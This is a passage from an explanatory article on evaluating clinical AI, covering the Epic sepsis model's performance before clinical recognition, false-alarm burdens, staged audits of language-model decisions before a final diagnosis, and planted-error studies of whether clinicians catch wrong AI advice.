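The 0.62 in the middle row is close to an earlier result from the same medical center. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), the study described at the start, found an AUROC of 0.63. Michigan Medicine says that team removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened, but Kamran and colleagues say the study tested predictions made before onset, and the near-identical figures fit their description better. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Michigan doesn't seem to be an outlier, since *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUROC of 0.65, though results varied widely between hospitals.

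### Is the test fair to the model?

An order is an imperfect sign of suspicion. Lactate was the first related order in 47% of the Michigan hospitalizations with sepsis, but doctors also order it for patients in whom they don't particularly suspect sepsis. More than a third of the lactate orders came from order sets, which bundle several tests. If a lactate test was routine, an alert an hour later might still have been informative. Using orders as a proxy can also make the model look better than it is, because a doctor may suspect sepsis for some time before ordering anything.

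Kamran and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with different proxies for recognition. When only antibiotics and fluids counted, the AUROC was 0.55. It was 0.53 for predictions made before the first blood culture and 0.61 for those made before the first fluids, but fewer than a third of the sepsis patients had an order for fluids, so that cut-off removed few predictions. With a more lenient proxy, the model appears to perform better than chance, but still not well.

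The other objection is that early predictions rest on less data. Patients' records held a median of 79 laboratory and medication orders by the time they met the sepsis criteria, compared with 22 at the first sign that clinicians had recognized the illness. Any model would do worse with so little data, whether or not it relied on clinicians' suspicions. To address this, the researchers divided the sepsis patients into five groups by the number of orders available. The model did worse before recognition than before onset in all five groups, although the gap narrowed as the number of orders rose.

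They also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 before onset to 0.51 before recognition. That drop of 0.09 is more than half the Epic model's drop of 0.15. This rough comparison suggests that label leakage explains part of the Epic model's decline, and that much of the rest comes from the difficulty of predicting sepsis early.

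The scoring rule may add to the decline. It uses the highest score from the whole stay for patients without sepsis or any related order, and half of the patients without sepsis stayed longer than 86 hours. For patients with sepsis, it stops counting scores when they met the criteria or earlier, and half met the criteria within 5 hours. The highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few, which could explain why the AUROC was 0.47, slightly below chance. That result alone doesn't show that the model ranks patients backwards.

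### Reading a lead time

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined the first version of the model in the emergency departments of two county hospitals in Houston, where it was in live use throughout 2023. Among 145,885 encounters, 2,253 had both an alert and sepsis. In half of these, the alert came after onset, and the median lead time was 0 minutes. The researchers measured lead time to a rise in an organ-failure score, not to when clinicians recognized the illness. In Michigan, clinicians had placed a related order before onset in 85% of sepsis cases, so if Houston's doctors behaved similarly, the lead time to clinical recognition would have been even shorter. The alert appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart, so some of the delay may have come from staff routines rather than the model.

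A median lead time covers only the patients whom the system flagged. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint on the second version, report a median lead time of 2 hours before onset. The model flagged only 650 of the 1,049 cases, so an alert came at least two hours ahead in about 325, or 31% of all cases. That share is more useful to a hospital than the median, because a system can raise its median lead time by missing the patients who deteriorate fastest.

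Very long lead times are also suspect. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that at one site, a quarter of the correct alerts came more than 42 hours before clinical recognition. Some of those patients may not yet have had an infection when the alert appeared, so a doctor who examined them would have found nothing and taken no action. To exclude such alerts, evaluators can count an alert as correct only if sepsis follows within a set period, such as 8 or 12 hours.

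### The second version of the Epic model

Epic released a second version in 2022. Hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients, and it performs considerably better. According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organizations were still using the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated the second version on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for predictions before onset and between 0.80 and 0.90 for predictions before clinical recognition. This drop of about 0.02 is much smaller than the one Kamran and colleagues found for the first version. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, the median lead time before clinical recognition ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

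The drop may be small partly because of how the researchers defined onset. They used Sepsis-3, which includes a culture and antibiotics, so onset often falls close to the doctors' first orders and the stricter cut-off removes few predictions. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also report that the first version did not maintain its performance in the same comparison.

The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. During the first hour, the second version gives no reliable score until a complete blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity from 60% to between 42% and 54%. The alerts were also live, so they may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics used to define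 sepsis, which would make the model look better than it is.

Hiding the output, as in a silent trial, removes that last problem. Dutta and colleagues repeated the Michigan test with the output hidden. They conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinical recognition. However, they had set Sepsis-3 onset at the qualifying culture or antibiotic order, so discarding the predictions made after those orders could hardly change the result, and it did not. Lactate is the only order in their test that is not part of the definition. Before the first lactate order, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall.

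Even that comparison is hard to interpret, because a second summary measure, which depends on PPV, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. AUROC and this measure would move in opposite directions if the analysis before lactate mainly covered patients who had a lactate test, among whom sepsis is more common and harder to tell apart from other serious illness. An AUROC of 0.75 is still far better than the first version's 0.47, so the second version probably gives some early information, though how much is less clear than Dutta and colleagues' conclusion suggests.

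Tuttle and colleagues raise a different doubt about these evaluations, which usually give each patient one score, the highest before the cut-off. In their version, they used the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and from the whole stay for patients without it. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 on 31,951 hospitalizations. When they instead tested every hour, starting two hours after admission, how well the model predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUROC fell to 0.62.

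The hourly figure is closer to what a clinician experiences, since nobody at the bedside knows in advance which score will be the patient's highest. But it is lower than the 0.84 that Dutta and colleagues found when they also evaluated individual predictions over eight hours. Tuttle and colleagues tested the version without local adjustment and averaged results hour by hour, so the model's result did not benefit from sepsis being more common soon after arrival. They also left out the first two hours, although 72% of the sepsis cases began within twelve hours of admission.

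### What early alerts cost in false alarms

The number of false alarms per true alarm is (1 − PPV) / PPV. This ratio depends heavily on what counts as a true alarm, so evaluations are comparable only when they define true alarms the same way.

| Evaluation | Version | What counts as a true alarm | PPV | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues | First | Patient flagged before any related order | 5% | 19 |
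| Ostermayer and colleagues | First | Sepsis within 6 hours of the alert | 7.6% | 12 |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Second | Patient flagged before onset | 13–26% | 3–7 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Second | Patient flagged before onset | 11.4% | 8 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second | Patient flagged within 8 hours before onset | 14.5% | 6 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second | Sepsis within 8 hours of an hourly check | 4% | 24 |

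Ostermayer and colleagues found that the PPV rose from 7.6% to 31.4% under a more generous rule that counted every alert in an encounter with sepsis as correct, including alerts after onset.

The model that Dutta and colleagues tested flagged 82% of sepsis cases and 21% of all encounters at the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity. It flagged about 42,000 encounters in less than six months, of which some 37,000 did not involve sepsis. If a nurse spent five minutes on each false alarm, they would take more than 3,000 hours in total. Raising the threshold did not solve the problem, because the PPV stayed below 50% even at scores that few patients reached.

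False alarms can also harm patients directly, by leading to unnecessary antibiotics or drawing staff away from someone who is sicker. And they teach clinicians to ignore the system. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, cites a figure from one large health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of the first version's alerts in 2023. (The commentary also reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, which misreads the AUROC of 0.87. The sensitivity was 79%.)

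Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for a few hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour mute would substantially cut the number of alerts but leave the PPV low. In the hourly analysis by Tuttle and colleagues, the same mute lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, trigger the mute and block alerts closer to onset.

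Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait for stronger evidence. The deployed version of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, held back its alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters over two years, with a sensitivity of 82%. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those, so they dismissed fewer than two alerts for each one they confirmed. This ratio isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table, though it looks far better than any of them. The clinicians saw the system's warning before judging each alert, and automation bias may have led them to confirm some alerts that were wrong.

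### Whether the alerts help patients

TREWS also has some of the most widely cited evidence of benefit. A study of its use in five hospitals analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a larger difference, 4.5 points, among patients whom the system also marked as high risk. It also notes that several authors disclosed financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells the technology.

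Every patient in this analysis had an alert. According to Physician's Weekly, the comparison group was patients whose alert nobody confirmed within three hours. The study therefore compares quick responses with slow or absent ones, and provides little evidence about what would have happened without TREWS. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, cautions that the clinicians' response was not randomized, so the groups may differ in other ways.

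For example, clinicians can easily confirm an alert for a patient with fever, low blood pressure and an obvious source of infection. A patient with heart failure and vague symptoms takes longer to assess, and may be more likely to die however fast the doctor responds. Suppose there are 1,000 patients of each kind, with mortality of 10% and 20%, and that clinicians quickly confirm 80% of the alerts for the first kind but only 40% for the second. Even if a quick response made no difference, mortality would be 13.3% among patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly and 17.5% among the rest. That gap of 4.2 points is larger than the one in the study. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but could do so only for differences that appeared in the records.

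The bias could also run the other way if clinicians responded fastest to the patients closest to death. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will probably confirm an alert at once, so a quick confirmation may mean that the doctor recognized the illness early and the alert contributed little.

Randomization avoids these problems. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a 2019 trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Clinicians received the Epic model's alerts for 285 patients, while the system recorded alerts for another 313 without showing them. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. They also spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning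 Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand that randomized groups of patients to a different machine-learning alert or usual care. In the alert group, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care.

The Cleveland trial predates the second version of the Epic model, but its result and the Michigan finding that the first version was no better than chance before clinical recognition could both be true, even in the same hospital. One study took place in an emergency department and the other covered a whole hospital, but they also differ in what they measure. The Michigan method tests whether the model can identify sepsis before doctors suspect it. An alert that comes after they suspect it may still lead to faster antibiotics, by reminding a busy doctor or bringing in a colleague. In Cleveland, the hospital's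 pharmacists valued the system most, because it connected them to the doctors' decisions. Alerts may not speed up treatment elsewhere, since Kamran and colleagues cite another study of the Epic model in which sepsis patients got their antibiotics no sooner.

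## Checking the decisions made before the final diagnosis

A sepsis alert carries one message, so an evaluator can judge it mostly by whether it was right and when it came. A language model that advises clinicians throughout a hospital stay recommends tests, treatments and eventually discharge, and changes its advice as results arrive. Many evaluations of such systems score only the final diagnosis. The invented case below, of a man who arrives with chest pain, refers to troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, and to an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries.

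| Checkpoint | New evidence | System's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Pain at rest; heart tracing and troponin normal | Repeat the troponin test and keep him in hospital |
| Day 1 | Second troponin high | Suspect a heart attack, but start no drug against clotting |
| Day 2 | Pain returns overnight | Discharge him with a clinic appointment |
| Day 3 | Angiogram shows a nearly blocked artery | Final diagnosis: heart attack |

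The system gets full marks because its final diagnosis is correct, even though it withheld a treatment for at least a day and then proposed sending home a man with an untreated heart attack. It reached the right diagnosis only because the real doctors kept him in hospital and ordered the angiogram.

Language models also tend to do best at the final diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases presented in stages. The models failed least often on the final diagnosis and most often on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the early findings. Failure rates on the differential often exceeded 80%. The marking was strict, since a model got credit only if it chose every correct option and no wrong one, and the researchers left optional reasoning modes off.

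An evaluation that releases evidence in stages still doesn't check earlier decisions if it scores only diagnoses. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1 model on the records of 79 real emergency patients at three points in their care. The model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases at triage and 79.7% at admission to a ward or intensive care, and did better than two senior physicians at every point. (The version later published in *Science* covers 76 cases and gives 67.1% at triage, according to epocrates.) But Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency department decisions often centre on how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, and their experiment did not score those decisions.

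### Replaying an admission

The preprint *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for rating the decisions made before the final diagnosis. The method replays a past admission from the patient's record.

1. Split the record into items of evidence, such as a blood result or a scan report, and date each one by when clinicians could first have known it. If the timing is unclear, use the latest plausible day, so that a mistake withholds information from the system rather than leaking it.
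2. Remove the clinicians' own assessments, plans, diagnoses and discharge orders.
3. Set a checkpoint at admission and another after each later day's results, before the clinicians acted on them.
4. At each checkpoint, give the system the evidence so far and its own earlier decisions. Ask for a working diagnosis, tests, treatment and a plan for where the patient should go next.
5. Rate every decision for clinical validity and for potential harm, using the evidence available at that checkpoint.
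6. Judge whether the final diagnosis is acceptable. Then count how many of the runs with an acceptable diagnosis contained an unsafe decision on the way, where a run is one system working through one case.

A decision scores 2 for validity if it is acceptable, 1 if it is suboptimal but defensible and 0 if it is unacceptable. Potential harm runs from 0 (none) to 3 (a credible risk of death, permanent injury or life-threatening deterioration), with 2 meaning moderate harm, such as a treatment delay that lets the patient get worse. Each decision takes the rating of its worst element, and Chen and colleagues call it potentially unsafe if its harm score is 2 or 3. The day-2 discharge in the invented case would probably score 0 for validity and 3 for harm.

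The two scales are separate because a blood test can be unjustifiable but harmless, while a reasonable treatment can carry real risk. An omission counts as unacceptable only if the action was due at that checkpoint or the system explicitly declined it. Otherwise, one missing drug would count as a new error every day.

Removing the clinicians' judgements from a record is difficult. Chen and colleagues gave the system the treatments patients had received, starting at the checkpoint after the day of treatment. A system can use a new heart drug in the record to infer what the doctors suspected, much as a sepsis model can use an order for antibiotics. In 79 of the 96 records from one hospital, the admission note also contained the diagnosis on the outpatient referral. The real doctors had that information too, so leaving it in was fair, but it made the diagnosis easier. The systems' working diagnosis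 already matched the final one at 87.4% of the checkpoints before the last, so for most of these patients the hard part was deciding what to do.

A replay also can't supply results that nobody obtained. If a system requests a scan that the doctors never ordered, it has to make its later decisions without the result.

### Guarding against hindsight

If the system can see the whole record, it can use results that came after the decision being checked. Chen and colleagues tested this by rerunning the hospital cases with all the objective evidence visible at every checkpoint. In 51.2% of the decisions before the last checkpoint, the systems explicitly relied on results that did not yet exist. Their working diagnoses matched the final one slightly more often than in the staged replay (90.9% against 87.4%), but far fewer of their decisions were defensible on the evidence available at the time (41.9%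 against 69.7%). An evaluator who checked only for agreement with the final diagnosis would have concluded that the systems did better with the complete record. An LLM judge produced these ratings and clinicians did not correct them, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

Raters are prone to hindsight as well. In the study they all knew the final diagnosis, which helps them recognise a danger that the system overlooked but may also lead them to blame earlier decisions for not anticipating the outcome. The LLM judge was therefore instructed to accept reasonable alternatives and not to penalise a system for missing a diagnosis before the evidence supported it. A harm score of 2 or 3 required a credible way that this particular patient could have been harmed. The human raters opened the checkpoints in order and could not change earlier ratings. They didn't see later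 results, what the real clinicians did next or which system had made the decision.

These precautions probably reduce hindsight bias, but every rater still knew the final diagnosis, so the study can't show how much bias remained. An evaluator could find out by hiding the diagnosis from a second group of raters and comparing the two groups' scores.

### Unsafe decisions behind correct diagnoses

Chen and colleagues replayed 300 cases from three sources. Of these, 96 were cardiology admissions from a teaching hospital in China, and 96 were similar admissions from MIMIC-IV, a research database of US hospital records. The other 108 were short teaching cases from a benchmark that Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built in *ASCENT* by dividing medical exam questions into stages. The researchers ran seven AI systems, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, open general models and models trained for medicine,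 on the Chinese cases. They ran only four on the other two sources. The rules for using MIMIC-IV did not allow its text to be sent to commercial services, so the researchers could not use it to test the systems that hospitals are most likely to buy.

An LLM judge rated every decision. The researchers then sampled 300 complete runs, and three raters from a pool of ten people with clinical backgrounds scored each decision in those runs. The researchers used the median score unless the three scores differed widely or a rater disputed a critical action. A senior physician decided those cases. The researchers then weighted the sample to represent all the runs, which gave the physician-calibrated rates below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

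| Source | Average checkpoints per case | Potentially unsafe decision on the way | Unacceptable decision on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital in China | 4.8 | 55.2% (42.9–66.9) | 24.8% (16.3–36.5) |
| MIMIC-IV | 5.8 | 76.2% (59.5–87.5) | 51.0% (34.9–66.9) |
| ASCENT | 2.7 | 39.6% (25.8–55.3) | 24.3% (18.5–32.0) |

All these percentages are for runs that ended in an acceptable final diagnosis. In the hospital cases, more than half of those runs included a decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm, and 11.3% included one that could have caused severe harm.

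Of the correct hospital runs, 55.2% contained a potentially unsafe decision and 24.8% contained an unacceptable one. At least 30% therefore contained a potentially unsafe decision but no unacceptable one, meaning the physicians considered the risky decision defensible. The 24.8% figure is more useful to a hospital looking for plain mistakes.

The sources differ partly because some have longer cases, and each extra checkpoint is another chance for error. When the researchers counted only the decisions at admission and the next checkpoint, the hospital figure fell from 55.2% to 40.5%, about the same as for the short ASCENT cases. The figures also depend on which systems are included, and the hospital figure was 63.6% for the three single models that ran on every source.

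GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of its hospital runs, but 35.2% of those correct runs contained a potentially unsafe decision, so about 59% of all its hospital runs reached an acceptable diagnosis without one. Ranking systems by final diagnosis could also mislead a buyer. Gemma-3-27B reached an acceptable diagnosis more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but its correct runs more often contained a potentially unsafe decision. The figures for individual systems are less certain than the overall ones because the researchers did not sample by system, and they estimated each system's rate partly from ratings of other systems' runs that the LLM judge had labelled the same way.

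The most common type of failure in the hospital cases was omitting a time-critical action, at 42.0%, followed by premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before ruling out the alternatives, at 15.0%. When Wu and colleagues graded single recommendations, most of the severe errors were also omissions.

### Why more evidence may not make decisions safer

In the hospital cases, the share of decisions that were potentially unsafe rose from 23.0% at admission to 29.0% at the second-to-last checkpoint, when discharge was close, even though more results had come in. Part of the rise may occur because a system can leave more things undone as a case progresses.

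Another possible reason is that models give too much weight to the first information they receive. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in emergency triage, where a nurse questions a patient and assigns an urgency level from 1 to 5. Six models assigned a level at five successive points in each nurse-patient conversation, based on the conversation up to that point. The researchers measured agreement with the correct level using a form of kappa that penalises large mistakes more than small ones.

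On complete written records, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They scored lower at every point in the conversations, and including more of the conversation did not significantly improve their scores. Deleting the opening exchange, in which the patient states the main complaint, changed the results at every later point, while deleting later exchanges made almost no difference. The models could pick out warning signs from the rest of the conversation when asked to. Yet four models whose internal probabilities the researchers could inspect gave the correct level a lower probability at the end of the conversation than at the start.

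In another experiment, the models could choose when to make a decision. Most did so within the first half of the conversation that remained after the opening exchange. Three emergency clinicians waited longer on the same 50 conversations and scored at least 0.887, compared with 0.295 for the best model, so the conversations evidently contained the information needed. However, a language model had written them from records with a known urgency level, which may have made them tidier than real conversations and easier for an experienced clinician to classify.

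This result is hard to reconcile with the emergency study by Brodeur and colleagues, in which the model's diagnoses improved as more evidence arrived. The two studies used different models, types of text and tasks. A model may be able to use new results to refine a diagnosis without adjusting its estimate of how urgent the case is, but nobody has compared these two tasks on the same patients.

### Rejecting an error and correcting it

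Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when someone objects to an unsafe decision. They stopped each run at its first error and restarted it several times from there with different feedback. In one version, the system received no feedback. In another, it was told only that its decision had not been accepted and that it should reconsider. In a third, it received a correction that stated the problem, the right action and the clinical reason. Clinicians rated the next two decisions in 150 such cases, drawn equally from the three sources, without knowing which feedback the system had received.

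| Feedback after the first error | Error resolved at the next checkpoint | New potentially unsafe decision within two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Rejection only | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Correction with clinical content | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Rejecting the decision resolved no more errors than saying nothing. A quarter of the errors disappeared after a rejection, but they probably would have disappeared anyway, for instance because a new result arrived. The format of a correction hardly mattered, since the same content written as ordinary prose resolved 72.6% of the errors.

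Some products let clinicians only accept or reject each recommendation, so they have nothing to reject when the system omits something. Rejecting a recommendation protects the patient from it, as long as the clinician knows what to do instead. But if these results carry over to practice, the same error will still be there at the next checkpoint about three times out of four, and someone, perhaps a colleague on another shift, will have to catch it again.

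A correction with clinical content is much more effective than a bare rejection, but the clinician still needs to check what the system does next. The error disappeared, leaving a defensible decision and no new potentially unsafe problem within two checkpoints, in only 39.6% of corrected cases. After a bare rejection, that share was at most 15.0%, because only 15.0% of cases had recovered at the first checkpoint. Correction led to more new problems, but this doesn't make it the worse choice. The estimated difference in new problems, 10.5 percentage points, is also imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1).

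Chen and colleagues suspect that some of the new problems arise when a system keeps following a correction after the facts have changed. Suppose a clinician tells the system to start a blood thinner, and the next day's results show internal bleeding. If the system continues the drug because of the earlier correction, it makes a new error. Claims that the latest evidence did not support made up 21.0% of the new problems after a correction and 13.0% after a rejection. This fits the explanation, but most of the new problems had other causes.

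The experiment only approximates what a clinician would do. A language model wrote the corrections, and the raters judged that 72.0% of them were clinically valid and 9.0% introduced a new risk. The LLM judge also chose the errors, and the clinicians' ratings confirmed only 84 of the 150. Among those 84, the share of errors resolved was 54 percentage points higher after a correction than after a rejection, and the share of cases with new problems was 11 points higher. The overall pattern therefore does not depend on the unconfirmed errors.

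### How far clinicians agree on potential harm

The ratings of harm are the least certain part of the audit. Before the main study, all ten raters scored the same 50 suspected errors. They often disagreed about whether there was an error at all (kappa 0.28). Agreement was lower still on the risk of moderate or severe harm (0.16), and almost no better than chance on which decisions were unacceptable (0.04). In the main study, agreement among the three raters of each decision was 0.63 on the final diagnosis but only 0.23 on the harm scale. Raters can disagree about which omissions matter, how long a treatment can safely wait, and where moderate harm becomes severe.

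The LLM judge rated 50.0% of all decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians. The clinicians gave a lower severity rating to 71.0% of the decisions the judge rated severe. The headline result for the hospital cases was 55.2%, but it would have been 77.0% using the judge's own ratings. A hospital that used such a judge without having clinicians re-rate a sample would get a result that mostly reflects how strict the judge is.

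Rating errors have a larger effect when a single unsafe decision is enough to count a whole run as unsafe. If raters wrongly call one safe decision in ten unsafe, a run with four decisions before the final one, all of them safe, has a 34% chance of counting as unsafe (1 − 0.9⁴). Using the median of three scores and sending wide disagreements to a senior physician reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. Evaluations should also report the share of individual decisions rated unsafe, which is less sensitive to this problem than the share of unsafe runs.

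The three senior physicians had co-authored the study and helped to write the criteria. They did not know which system had made a decision or how the LLM judge had rated it, which reduces the risk of bias. Independent clinicians have not yet repeated the audit.

The percentages don't measure how often patients were injured, because the systems' advice never reached a patient, and in practice a clinician would have stopped some of it. The MIMIC-IV sample also left out patients who died or needed intensive care, for whom delayed treatment might have mattered most. Chen and colleagues didn't rate the decisions made by the patients' own doctors, so a reader can't tell whether 55.2% is worse than ordinary care, or how much of it comes from a strict standard that many doctors would also fail. A hospital that repeats the audit on its own records could have the raters score its doctors' past decisions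 too, mixed in with the system's.

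## Testing whether clinicians notice wrong AI advice

A planted-error study directly measures how many of an AI system's errors clinicians would stop, which an audit of the system's outputs can't show. Researchers give clinicians cases with AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and count how often they follow the wrong advice. Waiting for the system's own errors would take much longer. If a system is wrong in one case in twenty, a clinician has to review about 240 cases to see a dozen errors.

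### Designing the study

The basic procedure has five steps.

1. Collect cases with a reliable reference standard, and prepare right and wrong advice for them.
2. Ask each clinician for an answer before showing any advice.
3. Show the advice, mixing right and wrong in random order so that participants can't predict the next error.
4. Record the final answer and the time taken to reach it.
5. Compare the first answer, the advice and the final answer with the reference standard.

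Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, recommend recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, so that evaluators can count how often clinicians changed a correct answer to an incorrect one, and how often they did the reverse. Without the initial decision, evaluators can't distinguish a clinician whom the AI misled from one who would have been wrong anyway.

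Clinicians who answer before seeing the AI's advice may resist it more than clinicians who see it straight away, because they have already committed to an answer. Researchers can avoid this by collecting the unaided answers in a separate session some weeks apart. But people don't always give the same answer twice, so some of the changes between sessions won't be caused by the AI.

The results for wrong advice also need a comparison. Some studies use a control group that receives error-free advice on the same cases, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the result. Others use a within-reader comparison, where each clinician gets right advice on some cases and wrong advice on others. This needs fewer participants, but the two sets of cases have to be equally hard. Researchers can arrange that by rotating the cases, so that a case with wrong advice for one clinician has right advice for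 another.

Neither comparison shows whether clinicians would have done better without the AI. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammogram reading, radiologists were right in 61% of decisions when they did not consult the AI, 78% when its suggestion was correct, and 28% when it was incorrect. Assuming the cases were equally hard, correct suggestions raised accuracy by 17 percentage points and incorrect ones lowered it by 33. Since 73% of the suggestions were correct, the gains slightly outweighed the losses, and overall accuracy with the AI was 65%.

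Researchers also choose between the system's real errors and invented ones. Real errors are the ones clinicians will meet in practice, but they tend to occur on hard cases, so a study of them includes many shared errors, which the clinician would have made without the AI. Researchers can spread invented errors over easy and hard cases, but a crude one is easy to spot and makes clinicians look more vigilant than they are. An error table from an audit of the same system helps researchers invent realistic errors.

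The planted errors should include omissions, because a study that plants only false alarms cannot measure how often clinicians overlook disease that the AI missed. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI support.

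Participants in an experiment usually have no patients waiting and no phone calls to answer, so they may check the AI's advice more carefully than they would at work. Researchers can set a time limit close to what clinicians face in practice, and ideally repeat the test with a shorter one to see how much detection declines.

Clinicians who know that some of the advice is deliberately wrong will look for mistakes, so most researchers hide this from participants and should explain it afterwards. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, also varied what radiologists believed about the study. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first without AI and then three times with sham AI results, 12 of them wrong (8 false alarms and 4 missed findings). In one condition, the researchers told the radiologists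 that the study would not save the AI's results. A radiologist who expects someone to compare their reading with the AI's result may be more reluctant to disagree with the AI.

### Measuring detection

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that clinicians reject, and the false override rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject. An evaluation needs both, because a clinician who rejected everything would have a perfect detection rate.

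Suppose an AI system advises on 1,000 cases and is wrong in 50 of them. Clinicians reject 60% of the wrong advice and 10% of the right advice.

| | AI wrong | AI right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician rejects the advice | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Clinician follows the advice | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The clinicians miss 20 of the AI's 50 errors and override 95 of its 950 correct outputs. Only 30 of their 125 overrides, or 24%, are justified. This share is low mostly because the AI is rarely wrong, so it doesn't show that the clinicians are bad at spotting errors. If the AI were wrong in 300 of the 1,000 cases and the clinicians still overrode the same proportions of wrong and correct outputs, 72% of their overrides would be justified.

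Signal-detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people tell signals from noise, offers a measure that doesn't depend on the error rate in this way. The measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), expresses how well clinicians distinguish wrong advice from right:

> d′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false override rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For the clinicians in the example, *z*(0.60) is 0.25 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.5. A clinician who rejects right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0.

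The measure separates skill from mere readiness to disagree. Suppose a second group of clinicians reviews the same 1,000 cases.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 60% | 85% |
| Right advice rejected | 10% | 31% |
| d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Errors that pass | 20 | about 8 |
| Right outputs overridden | 95 | about 295 |

The second group lets fewer errors through, but its clinicians are no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. They disagree more readily, so they stop 12 more errors but also override about 200 more correct outputs. A hospital that told its staff to be more sceptical and measured only the detection rate could mistake this change for better judgement.

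With few planted errors, d′ is unstable. If a clinician catches all of them, *z*(1) is infinite and d′ can't be calculated without a correction. The formula also assumes that the evidence for an error follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong advice, which may not hold when a few errors are glaring and the rest are subtle.

A clinician who rejects a wrong answer may still not reach the right one. If the clinicians in the first example reach the correct answer in only half of their 30 justified overrides, another 15 cases end in error. If every overridden right output also leads to a wrong final answer, the total is 130 errors (20 + 15 + 95), and accuracy falls from the AI's 95% to 87%. Clinician review could still reduce harm if the errors it prevents are much more serious than the ones it adds. Evaluators should therefore record the final answer as well as whether the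 clinician rejected the advice.

The remaining measure is the number of correct-to-incorrect switches, cases in which a clinician was right unaided but wrong after seeing the AI's answer. Of these measures, it comes closest to counting the errors the AI causes. Studies should report it alongside the number of incorrect-to-correct switches.

By comparison with the invented example, the figures from the mammography pilot imply that the radiologists rejected about 34% of the wrong suggestions and 22% of the right ones, for a d′ of only about 0.4. When they disagreed with the AI, they were correct 30% of the time. If the same radiologists used a system that was wrong in 5% of cases instead of 27%, they would be correct in about 6% of their disagreements with it.

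### Experiments with image readers

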